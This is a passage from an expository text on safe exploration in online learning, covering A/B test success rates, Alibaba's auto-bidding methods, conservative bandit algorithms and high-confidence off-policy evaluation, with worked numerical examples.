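Most ideas don't improve results, even when experienced teams believe in them. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) reported that about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved results, a third made no clear difference and a third made them worse. Success is rarer for products that companies have refined for years. GrowthBook's *Designing AB Testing Experiments for Long Term Growth* lists older success rates of 15% for Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and 10% for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix. In the two parts of Spotify that run most of its experiments, about 12% of experiments produce a clear improvement, according to the company's *Beyond Winning*.

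Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, says that Spotify abandons 42% of its experiments after detecting a decline in an important measure. But he later counts changes that merely failed to help as part of that 42%, so the share that did damage may be lower. The article also promotes testing software that Spotify sells.

Changes did better in *Squoosh Bench* (2026), which covers 318 past website tests. The changed version won 137 of them, the original won 113, and 68 were inconclusive. These tests are not a random sample, so they are weak evidence of the usual success rate.

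All these figures describe ideas that people had already judged worth testing. A learner that tried options at random would probably fail more often.

A low success rate also makes apparent successes less reliable. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are real improvements. Its tests detect 80% of the real improvements but wrongly flag 2.5% of the useless ideas as improvements. Of the roughly 102 ideas that appear to work, about 22 will be useless. But a shop loses much less by adopting a useless button than a patient does by receiving a useless drug.

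### Bidding practice in a simulated market

Advertisers on Taobao, a shopping site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, can let software bid for advertising slots. Researchers usually trained such software in a simulator built from past auctions, because they considered live trial and error unsafe. *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* (Mou, Huo and colleagues, 2022) showed that the simulator could be badly misleading.

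In the real auction, a rough screening reduces about a million candidate advertisers to about a hundred, and a more precise comparison then picks the winner. The simulator reproduced only the second stage. It also kept market prices fixed, whereas real prices change with everyone's bids.

Mou and colleagues compared ten bidding policies in the simulator and on the live platform. The policy that did best in the simulator came ninth live, and the one that did worst came fourth. The five policies with the highest simulated scores had an average live gain of 0.6%, compared with 2.9% for the other five. Ten policies are too few to show that the simulator was worse than choosing at random, but Alibaba clearly could not rely on it to choose between them.

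### SORL: exploring the real market within a limit

The researchers' alternative, SORL (sustainable online reinforcement learning), explores the real market but keeps its bids close to those of the system already in use. Its safety condition is

V(existing) − V(exploring) ≤ ε.

Here V is the total value of the advertising slots a policy can expect to win over a bidding period, such as a day. In the experiments, ε was 5% of the existing system's total. An individual bid can therefore be bad, as long as the expected total stays high enough.

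To apply this condition, the researchers made assumptions about the auction and calculated how fast the total could fall as a bid moved away from the usual one. Leaving out an adjustment for timing, the largest change that SORL may make to a bid is

ξ = ε / (L × n),

where L is the greatest possible loss per unit of change in the bid, and n is the number of time steps in which the system explores. Suppose the existing system wins slots worth 1,000 points a day, so SORL may lose 50. If moving the bid by one cent in one time step costs at most 2 points, a system that explores in five steps may move its bid by up to 5 cents in each. If it explores in only one step, it may move the bid by 25 cents. Within this range, SORL favours bids that the policy in training rates highly.

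In a live test with 1,300 advertisers, SORL's exploration reduced the value of the slots they won by 1.83%, compared with 3.32% for ordinary random variation around the existing bids. Both losses were within the 5% limit.

Three rounds of exploration added only about half a percentage point to the policy's gain, most of which came from using real records and a different training method. The researchers collected data from 10,000 advertisers, retrained the policy in rounds and tested each version on 1,500 advertisers. The first version, trained only on real records of the existing system before any exploration, won 3.20% more value than a policy newly trained in the simulator. The fourth version, trained after three rounds of exploration, won 3.75% more than the simulator-trained policy.

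Even this small gain is uncertain. In tests against the existing system, the first version gained 3.21% and each later version gained less than 1%, which is hard to reconcile with steady improvement.

If each exploration round cost 1.83%, a gain of 0.55 percentage points would take ten more periods, each as long as a round, to repay three rounds. A platform that gave the improved policy to all its advertisers would recover the cost sooner, but the advertisers in the exploration would still have paid for it.

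### The 2024 successor

In *Trajectory-wise Iterative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Auto-bidding*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that the right size for SORL's permitted range is very hard to determine, and that the range blocks good unusual bids as well as bad ones.

Their method, SEAS, instead checks each campaign's performance during the day. The exploring system must achieve at least (1 − ε) of the performance of a policy already known to be safe. Before making an unusual bid, SEAS adds the value won so far to the value it expects from making that bid and then returning to a safe policy. It makes the bid only if the total reaches the required minimum.

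Suppose the safe policy wins 1,000 points a day and the tolerance is 5%, so the minimum is 950. By noon a campaign has won 480 points and is expected to win another 475 after the unusual bid. The total is 955, so SEAS allows the bid. If the campaign had won only 460 points by noon, the total would be 935, and SEAS would make the safe bid.

Li and colleagues also changed how the system explores. If it raises a single bid at random, the underlying policy tends to lower the next one to keep spending steady, which cancels much of the experiment's effect. They therefore altered the policy's internal settings at the start of each day and kept them fixed for the whole day. One campaign might then bid high all day while another bids low, which makes the effects of each strategy clearer.

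In a simulation, researchers measured how much a new policy improved after learning under different restrictions. The three restricted methods had the same 5% tolerance.

| Restriction on exploration | Improvement in the new policy |
|---|---|
| None | 15.2% |
| SEAS | 10.9% |
| Fixed range, as in SORL | 3.3% |
| Very small variations | 2.3% |

SEAS thus gave up about a quarter of the possible improvement, while the fixed range gave up more than three-quarters. SEAS also stayed within every tolerance the researchers tried. However, its proof assumes that the predicted value of the rest of the day is correct. In practice, the system estimates that value from records, so a poor estimate could let a harmful bid through.

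Li and colleagues collected data from 20,000 campaigns on Alibaba's live platform in each of four rounds. After each round, they ran a ten-day test with 1,500 campaigns. The successive policies won 1.82%, 2.21%, 2.94% and 3.59% more value than a fixed policy trained on earlier records. This is stronger evidence than SORL's that repeated exploration helps, but the researchers report the loss from exploring only for their simulation, not the live platform.

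### Newer bidding systems

In *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search*, Mou, Lv and colleagues (2025) went back to learning only from records instead of exploring the live market, citing safety. They trained one model to score spending plans and another to look for plans with higher scores, while keeping the plans close to good ones in the records. Without these constraints, some plans overspent and others left much of the budget unused. In live tests with 6,000 advertisers over 19 days, the system increased the value of sales by 3.0–3.4% compared with four older methods.

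New advertisers are harder to serve because they have few records, and those often come from cautious bidding. In *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration*, Yao, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a system which kept retraining on its own plans soon stopped improving. When they steered it towards plans unlike those in its data, within three rounds it overtook a system trained on a full set of records. They tested this on AuctionNet, a simulated benchmark, so the result may not carry over to a real market.

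*HOBA* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese video company Kuaishou that does learn live, but mainly by choosing which bidding program to use. Every two minutes it picks one of five to ten programs already trained on past auctions, giving a bonus to those it has used less, much as UCB1 does. On AuctionNet, choosing among the programs at random scored 17% below the full system, but only about 8% below the best single program. A bad choice is therefore unlikely to be disastrous, although the system has less chance of discovering a completely new strategy.

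In December 2025, the researchers extended HOBA from 5% of advertisements to 20% and then to all of them. At the 20% stage, campaigns that met their cost targets accounted for 93.2% of spending, compared with 90.0% under the previous system. HOBA also increased the return on advertising spending by 4.9% in 623 campaigns with no history, which suggests that a list of tested programs can reduce early-phase problems.

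### New items in recommender systems

A music service that adds new songs every day has to recommend some of them before it knows who will like them. Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues studied this problem in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025), using films and Wikipedia documents instead of live users.

In the Wikipedia experiment, a system had to choose a label for each document. The existing policy could use 8,000 labels, and the researchers added 2,000 new ones. They required new policies to achieve at least 95% of the existing policy's performance. Two ordinary methods, which learned from records and added some exploration, fell below this limit in all 30 runs, whether the existing policy was poor, medium or good. On average, they performed 16–44% worse than the existing policy. The film experiment showed that such methods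 fail because they overrate choices they have little or no evidence about.

The researchers' first remedy, Safe OPG, trains a policy on half of the records and uses the other half to cautiously estimate how well that policy would perform. If the estimate is too low, it pulls the policy back towards choices that have worked before. Because the records contain no results for new items, the estimate gives no credit for recommending them, so Safe OPG stays safe largely by avoiding the items it is supposed to explore.

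Their second method, DEPSUE, spreads learning over several releases. If one release performs better than required, the surplus allows riskier exploration in the next. For example, if the minimum is 95 and the first release scores 103, the second needs only 87 to keep the average at 95. Users of the second release may therefore get a service well below the stated minimum.

When the existing policy was already good, the results were as follows:

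| Method | Runs below the limit | Performance (existing policy = 100) | New items chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning from records | 30 of 30 | 56 | 13.1% |
| Safe OPG | 0 of 30 | 104 | 1.1% |
| DEPSUE with five releases | 2 of 30 | 97 | 2.4% |
| Random new items in 5% of cases | 0 of 30 | 98 | 5.0% |

The simplest safe method explored the most. It could not break the limit, because a recommendation could never earn less than zero and the existing policy still made 95% of the choices. DEPSUE did better when the existing policy was poor, choosing new items 10.8% of the time and still performing 3% better than that policy. A company would benefit most from DEPSUE if its current system were weak, but it might not know in advance that the system is weak.

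### Losing an advertiser's budget

Wu and colleagues warn that a single badly judged bid can use up a day's budget within minutes, though they do not present this as an actual incident. A budget cap limits the loss, but the budget may be large. Campaigns in the HOBA test had daily budgets of $5,000 to $50,000. A large company could absorb one bad day, but a small company that had saved its whole advertising budget for a product launch might not recover.

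An average can hide such a case. SORL's average loss of 1.83% across 1,300 equally sized advertisers would be the same if about 24 of them had lost everything and the rest had lost nothing. SORL's limits on individual bids make this very unlikely. But SORL and SEAS both limit only the expected loss, so an unlucky campaign can still lose more than 5%.

HOBA also limits each bid directly. A bid can typically change by no more than 20% at a time, and it can never exceed three times the advertiser's target cost. These limits slow the losses from a mistake, but the advertiser still needs a budget cap to stop them if the mistake continues.

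### Losing customers

Quick feedback is useful only if early results point in the same direction as later ones, and they usually do. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

The exceptions include some serious mistakes. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality controls, such as those against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant for some users. They had to search more to complete the same task, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

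A learner rewarded for a week's activity could have chosen the worse version in both cases. It would have recorded the extra clicks as a success. More exploration would not have corrected this mistake unless someone also measured what happened later. Restoring the old version would not necessarily bring back people who had left.

Early results can correctly show that a change does harm but understate how much. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment at the music service Pandora in which the effects of changing the number of advertisements could more than double between two months and a year. A company that stopped measuring after two months could show too many advertisements without realising how many listeners it would lose.

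### Profiting from gambling or debt problems

The most troubling case is when the learner succeeds. In a hypothetical example, a betting site offers a free $10 bet to 10,000 customers. Because of the offer, 95% of them lose an extra $8 each, so the site loses $2 on each. The other 5% have a gambling problem and lose an extra $150 each, so the site earns $140 on each. The site earns $51,000 if it sends the offer to everyone and $70,000 if it sends it only to the customers with a gambling problem.

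Even without medical information in its data, the learner could end up targeting people with gambling problems, because it might find that the offer works best on people who deposit money late at night or bet again immediately after losing. Similarly, a system that advertises expensive loans might learn to target people who are already struggling to repay other debts.

Much of the harm would come after exploration had ended, when the system used what it had learned. Limits on lost reward, such as SORL's and DEPSUE's, would not stop that harm. The operator would have to forbid such targeting, cap customers' losses or subtract those losses from the reward.

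Rydberg describes checks that can catch a change which helps the average user but makes the service worse for a particular group. On a betting site, such a check would help only if it measured harm to customers as well as revenue and visits. Sigerson and colleagues report that in ordinary games, charging players too aggressively can eventually reduce revenue because players leave. But people with a gambling problem may keep coming back, so an offer that harms them could look successful even in a two-year experiment.

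## Keeping a learner close to the existing standard

Alibaba let its bidding software explore as long as it was expected to keep at least 95% of the value that a trusted policy would have won. Researchers call this conservative exploration. Since 2016 they have worked out how a learner can respect such a limit from its first decision onwards, and how much the limit reduces learning. Most of their proofs cover the running total of results rather than each decision, which suits an advertiser with thousands of small bids better than a hospital, where each loss falls on a particular patient.

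### What counts as a violation

Under the usual definition, a learner commits a performance violation when its total expected reward drops below a set share of what the baseline policy would have earned over the same decisions. To avoid one, it must satisfy

r(a₁) + … + r(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) × [r(b₁) + … + r(b_t)]

at every time t. Here a_t is the learner's action at time t, b_t is the action the baseline would have chosen, r is the expected reward, and α is the tolerance. With α = 0.05, the learner's total must be at least 95% of the baseline's after the first decision, after the hundredth and after the last. Good results in the past can make up for a bad trial now, but the hope of good results later cannot.

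The rule uses expected rewards because actual results depend partly on luck. Suppose a hospital's standard drug helps 70% of patients, or 14 out of 20 on average. With a 5% tolerance, the minimum is 13.3. Even if the hospital gives all 20 patients the standard drug, there is a 39% chance that it helps 13 or fewer. The hospital would therefore often break a rule based on actual results, even without experimenting.

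A stricter version applies the limit to each decision separately:

r(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) × r(b_t) for every t.

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) uses this form, which researchers call a stage-wise constraint. The learner cannot use earlier good results to offset later bad ones. When treatment involves many decisions, a designer can also set the limit for each episode, such as one patient's hospital stay.

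### How a learner earns its trials

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard method for the cumulative rule. Its example is a fictional company that wants to improve its website but cannot fall more than 10% short of its current revenue at any point. The paper's algorithm, Conservative UCB, first picks the action with the highest upper-confidence-bound score, as UCB1 would. It then calculates the total using the lowest plausible value, given the data, for this action and for every alternative it has already tried. If that total meets the minimum, it takes the action. Otherwise it uses the baseline.

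Suppose the baseline earns 100 per round, the tolerance is 5%, and an untested action might earn nothing. Each baseline round earns 5 more than the required 95, and each trial could fall 95 short.

| Baseline rounds so far | Total if the next trial earns 0 | Required total | Trial allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,045 | No |
| 18 | 1,800 | 1,805 | No |
| 19 | 1,900 | 1,900 | Yes |
| 200 | 20,000 | 19,095 | Yes |

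The learner therefore needs 19 baseline rounds before its first trial. After 200 baseline rounds, it has saved 1,000 points, enough for ten trials even if they all earn nothing. With a 1% tolerance, it would need 99 baseline rounds for each such trial.

Trials usually earn something, which lets the learner make more of them. In *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, Du, Wang and Huang (2021) describe a learner that counts the rewards its past trials earned and assumes zero reward only for the next one. In the example, this learner can make 61 trials in a row after its 200 baseline rounds if each trial earns 80. If each earns more than 95, it never has to return to the baseline.

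Conservative UCB gives credit more slowly, because it counts only what an action can be shown to earn on average. Suppose a learner has one alternative, which succeeds 80% of the time, and the guarantee is allowed a 5% chance of failing. Under Wu and colleagues' simplest formula, the alternative gets no credit until it has 46 results. Until then the learner must count every trial as a complete failure, and it needs 874 baseline rounds to cover them. A tighter formula in the same paper reduces this to 13 results and 247 baseline rounds.

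Learning is faster when results for one person are informative about others. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) assume that the expected reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a visitor's device and an advertisement's subject. Their algorithm, CLUCB, tracks all the weights that fit the results so far. It selects the action that looks best under the most favourable of these weights, then scores that action, together with the actions it has already tried, under the least favourable ones. It takes the new action only if the total does not fall too far below that of the existing standard.

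In simulations with 100 actions and a baseline that always chose the tenth-best action, CLUCB never broke its limit. The same learner without the safety check broke it in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when the tolerance was small.

### The price of safety

An operator could protect its revenue more simply, by using the baseline until it had saved enough to cover everything a learner might lose over the whole period. Wu and colleagues call this BudgetFirst and show that it is very wasteful. With K alternatives, T decisions and an average baseline reward of μ₀ on a scale from 0 to 1, the worst-case regret is roughly

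- √(KT) for an ordinary learner with no limit
- √(KT) + K / (αμ₀) for Conservative UCB
- √(KT) / (αμ₀) for BudgetFirst

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

With ten alternatives, a 5% tolerance and a baseline that earns 0.5, the three formulas give about 3,200, 3,600 and 126,000 over a million decisions. These figures show only rough proportions. Conservative UCB adds a nearly fixed amount to the loss from learning to keep it safe, while BudgetFirst multiplies the whole loss by 40.

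The amount added for safety matters much more when there are few decisions. Over 1,000 decisions, the ordinary learner's figure is 100, and safety still adds 400. A large advertising platform would hardly notice the addition, but a hospital treating a rare disease might run out of patients before the learning brought any benefit.

Wu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can eliminate this regret. In some environments, any learner that meets the constraint must have regret of at least about K / (51αμ₀), so halving the tolerance α doubles this minimum. The result holds even if the learner has to meet the constraint only at the end of the period.

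Most real problems are easier than the worst case. Each round spent on the baseline gives up the difference in reward between the baseline and the best action. Waiting therefore loses little when the baseline is good and a lot when it is poor, which is also when the operator has the most to gain from learning.

In Wu and colleagues' simulations, the baseline earned 0.5 on average, one alternative earned 0.6 and three earned 0.4. With a 10% tolerance, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as the unrestricted learner. Another method, which had to meet the limit only at the end, had low regret but explored heavily at the start and broke the limit in early rounds.

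Later work slightly improved the guarantees. The extra reward that Conservative UCB loses by staying safe grows slowly with the number of decisions, but Kazerouni and colleagues proved that this loss stops growing for CLUCB. Du and colleagues proved the same for several types of bandit problem.

Like UCB1's guarantee, these results assume stable conditions. If rewards can change in any way, Wu and colleagues can guarantee only that the added loss is at most about K / (αμ₀)², which is 16,000 instead of 400 in the example above. They could not tell whether a better method would reduce it.

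### When one decision affects the next

In a bandit problem, a learner can reliably recover by returning to the baseline, because its earlier actions don't change the conditions of the next round. This is less reliable in reinforcement learning, where they can. For example, a drug might bring a patient's blood pressure back to normal today but damage the kidneys, so that even standard care works less well tomorrow. Garcelon and colleagues made this point in 2020, when they extended conservative exploration to sequences of decisions.

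Garcelon and colleagues compare the baseline with the expected reward of the particular series of policies that the learner has used. They did not use actual rewards, because even the best possible policy can get low rewards by chance. They also rejected a policy's long-run average, which can be far from what it earns in its first weeks. The average over every way the learning might have gone is a sensible standard, but an operator sees only one run and cannot estimate it.

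Their algorithm keeps a range of plausible models of how the system behaves. It uses the most favourable model to pick a new policy, then uses an unfavourable one to test whether that policy is safe. In a simulated stockroom, where the baseline earned 94% of the best possible profit, the algorithm never broke its limit. An unrestricted learner broke the limit many times in the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps.

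Staying safe also requires more use of the baseline when the process never restarts. The learner may then have to use it for a number of steps that grows with the square root of T. If the process restarts after a fixed number of steps, as when a new patient arrives, the number of episodes under the baseline grows only logarithmically.

The proof for the unending process assumes that every policy eventually reaches every possible state. This is reasonable for a stockroom, which can always be refilled, but false for a patient who may die or permanently lose an organ. The theorem therefore does not cover the losses that matter most in medicine.

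Modelling how a patient or market will respond can also be impractical when doses or prices vary continuously. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) avoids using a model by reusing records from earlier policies to estimate how a new one would perform. Its guarantee requires the policies to be similar enough for the old records to be informative. It might cover a small change of dose, but not a switch to a drug that no earlier policy used.

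### Learning from comparisons

Some systems get no numerical reward and learn only which of two items a person prefers, such as two search results or answers from a language model. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) extended the cumulative rule to this setting in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*. They score each item by its probability of beating the best one available, and require the total score of the better items from each pair to keep up with the baseline's total.

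CLUCB's safety test does not carry over to learning from comparisons. Comparisons show how much better one item is than another but not how good either is, so the learner may never become certain of its total reward. It may then keep returning to the baseline and never improve. Comparing the baseline item with itself would also give it no information. Deb and colleagues therefore test safety using differences between items, and pair the baseline with an item the learner needs more data on.

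They ran two simulations of 10,000 rounds, one with a simple linear formula for people's preferences and one with more complex preferences. The safety ratio in the table is the learner's total score divided by the baseline's.

| | Linear preferences | Complex preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Required safety ratio | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Lowest ratio, unrestricted learner | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| Time below the limit, unrestricted learner | about 100 rounds | about 190 rounds |
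| Lowest ratio, conservative learner | 0.991 | 1.014 |
| Regret, conservative learner (unrestricted = 1) | 1.39 | 2.69 |
| Regret, baseline only (unrestricted = 1) | 4.9 | 6.6 |

The unrestricted learners broke the limit only briefly, at the start. Preventing this raised regret by 39% in one case and 169% in the other, though never learning would have raised it far more. The ratios are averages over 50 runs, so the ratio in a single run could have been lower. The rule also lets the learner show a user one bad item as long as the other is good. That is harmless in a list of search results, but a patient who takes two drugs gets the effects of both.

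### When nobody knows how good the baseline is

Many of these methods assume that the operator knows the baseline's reward. If the operator doesn't, the learner can compare a low estimate of its own reward with a high estimate of the baseline's. Kazerouni and colleagues proved that this works, but their upper bound on the reward lost to safety rises faster as the tolerance shrinks than it does when the baseline's reward is known.

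Using separate estimates can also make the test far too cautious. Suppose the baseline earns between 80 and 120, and the learner proposes to do exactly what the baseline would do. With a 5% tolerance, the test compares the learner's lowest possible reward, 80, with 95% of the baseline's highest, 114, and finds a possible shortfall of 34. But both rewards come from the same action, so they are equal, and the proposal exceeds the 95% requirement by at least 4, which is 5% of 80.

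Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, fixes this by estimating the difference between the two rewards directly. He also rechecks past trials as new data come in, so a pessimistic early estimate does not count against the learner forever. He tested both changes in simulations where each learner started with 20 past records and made 200 decisions.

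| Safety test | Baseline use, varied records | Gain over baseline | Baseline use, baseline-only records | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 88.2% | 0.8% | 94.1% | 0.1% |
| Direct comparison | 19.4% | 5.6% | 91.8% | 0.1% |
| Direct comparison with rechecking | 0.5% | 6.1% | 12.1% | 1.9% |
| None | 0% | 6.1% | 0% | 2.7% |

When the records covered a variety of actions, the learner with the best safety test lost almost none of the possible gain. It lost more when the records covered only the baseline, as a hospital's or lender's usually do, but it still kept most of the gain. With baseline-only records, the learner without a safety test broke the limit in 16.4% of episodes. No learner with a safety test ever broke it.

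Cheng also lets an operator give the learner a starting allowance. In the earlier example, 950 points would cover ten trials on the first day, without any baseline rounds. The operator would accept a known loss in exchange for faster learning, as a lender does when it sets aside money for trial loans.

### Can the total loss stay nearly constant?

A percentage limit allows the total loss to grow over time. If the baseline earns 100 points a round and the tolerance is 5%, the learner may be 5 million points behind after a million rounds. Some researchers therefore aim for a total loss that hardly grows.

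A learner can stay close to the existing standard when it sees the result of every option, as a small investor does. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives an algorithm whose expected loss against the baseline grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of rounds. The algorithm also learns well in both stable and changing conditions, within limits on how strongly those conditions react to the learner.

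A learner that sees only the results of its own choices needs help from the baseline. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, by the same three researchers (2026), presents an algorithm for this case that achieves a similarly small loss if the baseline uses each component of the available actions at least occasionally. When choosing a driving route, for example, the baseline must sometimes take each road, but it need never take the best route as a whole. The algorithm starts by mixing its own choices with the baseline's. It relies more on its own as evidence builds up that they can improve on the baseline, and restarts more cautiously if its losses from learning exceed a set limit.

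Hu and colleagues show that such strict protection can prevent the learner from finding the best action if the baseline never tries some option. The learner's allowance is so small that it can hardly ever test the missing option, so its regret may have to grow almost in proportion to time, as T / log T. Ignoring constants, that is about 72,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for a learner whose regret grows with the square root of T.

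A lender that always refuses certain applicants is in this unfavourable position. One that already approves a few of them at random, as Monedo did in Spain, has a baseline that provides the missing information. But this kind of protection applies to the average loss over many possible runs, whereas CLUCB guarantees that a single run will very probably stay within its limit throughout.

### When one patient pays for the average

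Suppose that each round in the worked example is a patient, where 100 means recovery and 0 means death. After 200 recoveries, the cumulative rule would permit ten deaths in a row, because the earlier patients' good results would offset the harm to the next ten. A learner would not aim for this, but the guarantee does not exclude it.

Xu and colleagues designed their per-patient limit to prevent this. Earlier algorithms use the baseline for several patients, then experiment throughout one patient's treatment. At each step of a treatment, if the chosen action is expected to fall short of the best policy known so far, Xu and colleagues add the shortfall to the patient's total. They subtract nothing when an action does better. If two actions fall short by 3 and 4 points and a third gains 6, the patient's total is 7, not 1.

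To avoid exploring only the early stages of treatment, the algorithm records the patient's condition when it has to stop exploring. It treats later patients conservatively until one of them reaches that condition, then resumes exploring.

In the HIV simulation, the best result with this method was between 3.72 and 3.84 million on the researchers' scale, depending on the allowance. An ordinary learner reached 3.82 million, and one that never explored on purpose reached 3.75 million. The per-patient limit reduced performance only slightly, but in this case exploration had little benefit to begin with.

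The proof assumes that no single experimental action can use up more than half of a patient's allowance. Someone must therefore remove potentially fatal doses from the list before learning begins. The proof also assumes, like the one for the stockroom, that the system can reach every state under any policy.

A limit on every decision would be even stricter. In the worked example, it would forbid any action that might earn less than 95, so the learner could never try an action it had no information about. Lin and Moothedath avoid this problem by adding small random changes to the baseline action. If reward changes in proportion to the action, a mixture of 95% baseline and 5% of an action that earns nothing still earns 95. This could work for an insulin dose or an advertising bid, which a system can adjust slightly, but not for a choice between two operations.

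A hospital could instead give each patient a 5% chance of the untested operation. Each patient's expected result would still be at least 95. But any patient selected for the operation would face its full risk, so the hospital would meet the limit without making the operation any safer.

### Poor baselines and mistaken assumptions

A learner can satisfy these rules while giving people bad treatment. In the British ECMO trial, a learner with conventional care as its baseline and a 5% tolerance would have needed only 39% survival. It could have met that minimum by never using ECMO, which achieved 68%.

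Xu and colleagues propose updating the baseline as results come in. Once the data show that a treatment works better, the learner must use it or something nearly as good. Wu and colleagues suggest a simpler change: the learner falls back on whichever action has the best guaranteed reward so far, instead of always returning to the original baseline. Both remedies require the learner to have tried the better treatment enough times to be confident in it.

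An operator that underestimates its baseline sets the limit too low. For example, records before the Harvard ECMO trial put babies' survival on conventional care at 20% or less, but in the trial it was 60%. A treatment that saved 30% would have looked like a clear improvement on the records, even if it was much worse than conventional care. Continuing to give some patients the baseline treatment, and estimating its performance from their results, would help reveal such an error.

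The effect of a percentage limit also depends on where the reward scale starts. Suppose a lender earns an average of $20 per loan and could lose $375 on a trial loan. With a 5% tolerance, it must keep an average of $19, so it needs 394 ordinary loans to cover one trial. But many bandit algorithms require rewards between 0 and 1, so a programmer might add $375 to every result to remove the negative numbers. The baseline becomes $395 and the minimum $375.25, which corresponds to a real profit of 25 cents per loan. The lender would then need only 19 ordinary loans per trial and could lose nearly all its profit without breaking the rule. To avoid this, the lender should set the limit in dollars before anyone rescales the rewards.

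Even a correctly set limit holds only if the learner's assumptions are true. Cheng notes that his study did not test rewards that depart from a linear formula, conditions that change over time, or wrong estimates of how much results vary. To improve the learner's performance in their experiment with linear preferences, Deb and colleagues reduced their uncertainty margins to a twentieth of what their theorem requires. The learner still met the limit on average, but the theorem no longer guaranteed that it would.

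Du and colleagues' rule needs fewer assumptions. It requires only a known baseline reward and a correct figure for the worst possible result of one trial, without a formula for rewards or a confidence level. An operator could adapt it to delayed results by counting every pending trial as if it had earned nothing. With that change, at most ten trials could be awaiting results after 200 baseline rounds in the worked example, however long the results took.

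## What can be shown before a system goes live

The rules for conservative exploration limit what a learner can lose once it is running. A hospital or bank would rather know beforehand that a new policy is safe, but proving that an action is safe requires data on that action, and collecting the data means taking the action. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) write in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried".

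Developers try to avoid the risks of live exploration by using evidence from past records, simulators and trial runs in which nobody acts on the system's outputs. This evidence can reveal a bad policy, but it provides the least information about actions that nobody has taken.

### Reweighting past records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from records made under another one. The usual method, importance weighting, gives each record the weight

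w = (chance that the new policy takes the recorded action) / (chance that the old policy took it).

The estimate is the average of weight times reward over all the records. The records contain more of the actions that the old policy took often, but dividing by its chance of taking each action cancels this out, leaving the average reward under the new policy's choices.

Suppose clinicians gave a certain dose in 1% of similar cases, and a new policy would always give it. Of 1,000 records, about 10 involve that dose. Each of those 10 has a weight of 1/0.01 = 100, and the other 990 have a weight of 0. If seven of the ten patients survived, the estimated survival rate under the new policy is 7 × 100 / 1,000 = 70%. But with only ten patients, a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93% would be consistent with this estimate.

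The effective sample size gives a quick warning of this problem. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) recommends calculating it as

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the example this is 1,000² / 100,000 = 10.

The basic estimate of survival can also exceed 100%. If 15 patients happened to receive the dose and 12 survived, the estimate would be 120%. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of records gives 80%, but introduces some bias.

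If clinicians never gave the dose, there are no records to reweight. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows that the estimate then tends to be too low, because the untried action adds nothing to it. Underestimating is the safer error, but it also means the method cannot provide evidence in favour of a dose that nobody has given.

### From an estimate to a guarantee

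A hospital considering a new policy needs to know how bad it might be, as well as how good it looks on average. Thomas and colleagues therefore calculate a lower bound that the policy's true performance exceeds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%.

The main difficulty is that a few records can have enormous weights. In one simulated test, true performance had to lie between 0 and 1, but a single weighted result could in theory reach about 2.5 billion. A standard formula that allows for such a result gave a lower bound on performance of about −5.8 million, even with 100,000 records.

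Thomas and colleagues reduce every weighted result above a threshold c to c itself. This can only lower the average, so the bound remains valid, but extreme values no longer dominate it. With the same threshold for every record, the formula is

lower bound = average − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Here n is the number of records, s² is the variance of the capped results, and δ is the permitted chance of error, such as 0.05. In the simulated test, this gave a bound of 0.154, close to the average of 0.191.

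The bound for the rarely used dose, however, is 0.70 − 0.72 − 0.86 = −0.88, which is too low to be of any use to the hospital. If the proportions stayed the same, the hospital would need about 21,000 records, 210 of them with the dose, to show that more than half of patients would survive on it. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes that such methods can need prohibitively large amounts of data. Approximate methods need less, but their guarantees are not exact. The AI Clinician's developers defended one in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), while acknowledging that off-policy evaluation is "a very difficult problem".

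Advertisers can often collect enough data to show that a new policy is better before they use it. Thomas and colleagues tested their method in a simulator trained on data from a large company's website. The existing policy produced 0.0765 clicks per visitor history, each covering 20 advertising decisions, and the new policy produced 0.086. It took 2 million histories to raise the lower bound on the new policy's performance to 0.077, just above the existing policy. The real site had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it might collect that many histories in about a week.

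*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, a companion paper by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, describes a method that lets the user set a minimum performance and the permitted chance of proposing a policy that falls below it. The records used for such a check must be separate from those used to train the policy. Otherwise, a dose that looked good only by chance would pass the check because the same patients' results would be counted again. Kiyohara and colleagues split their data for this reason.

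### The Safe Exploration Algorithm

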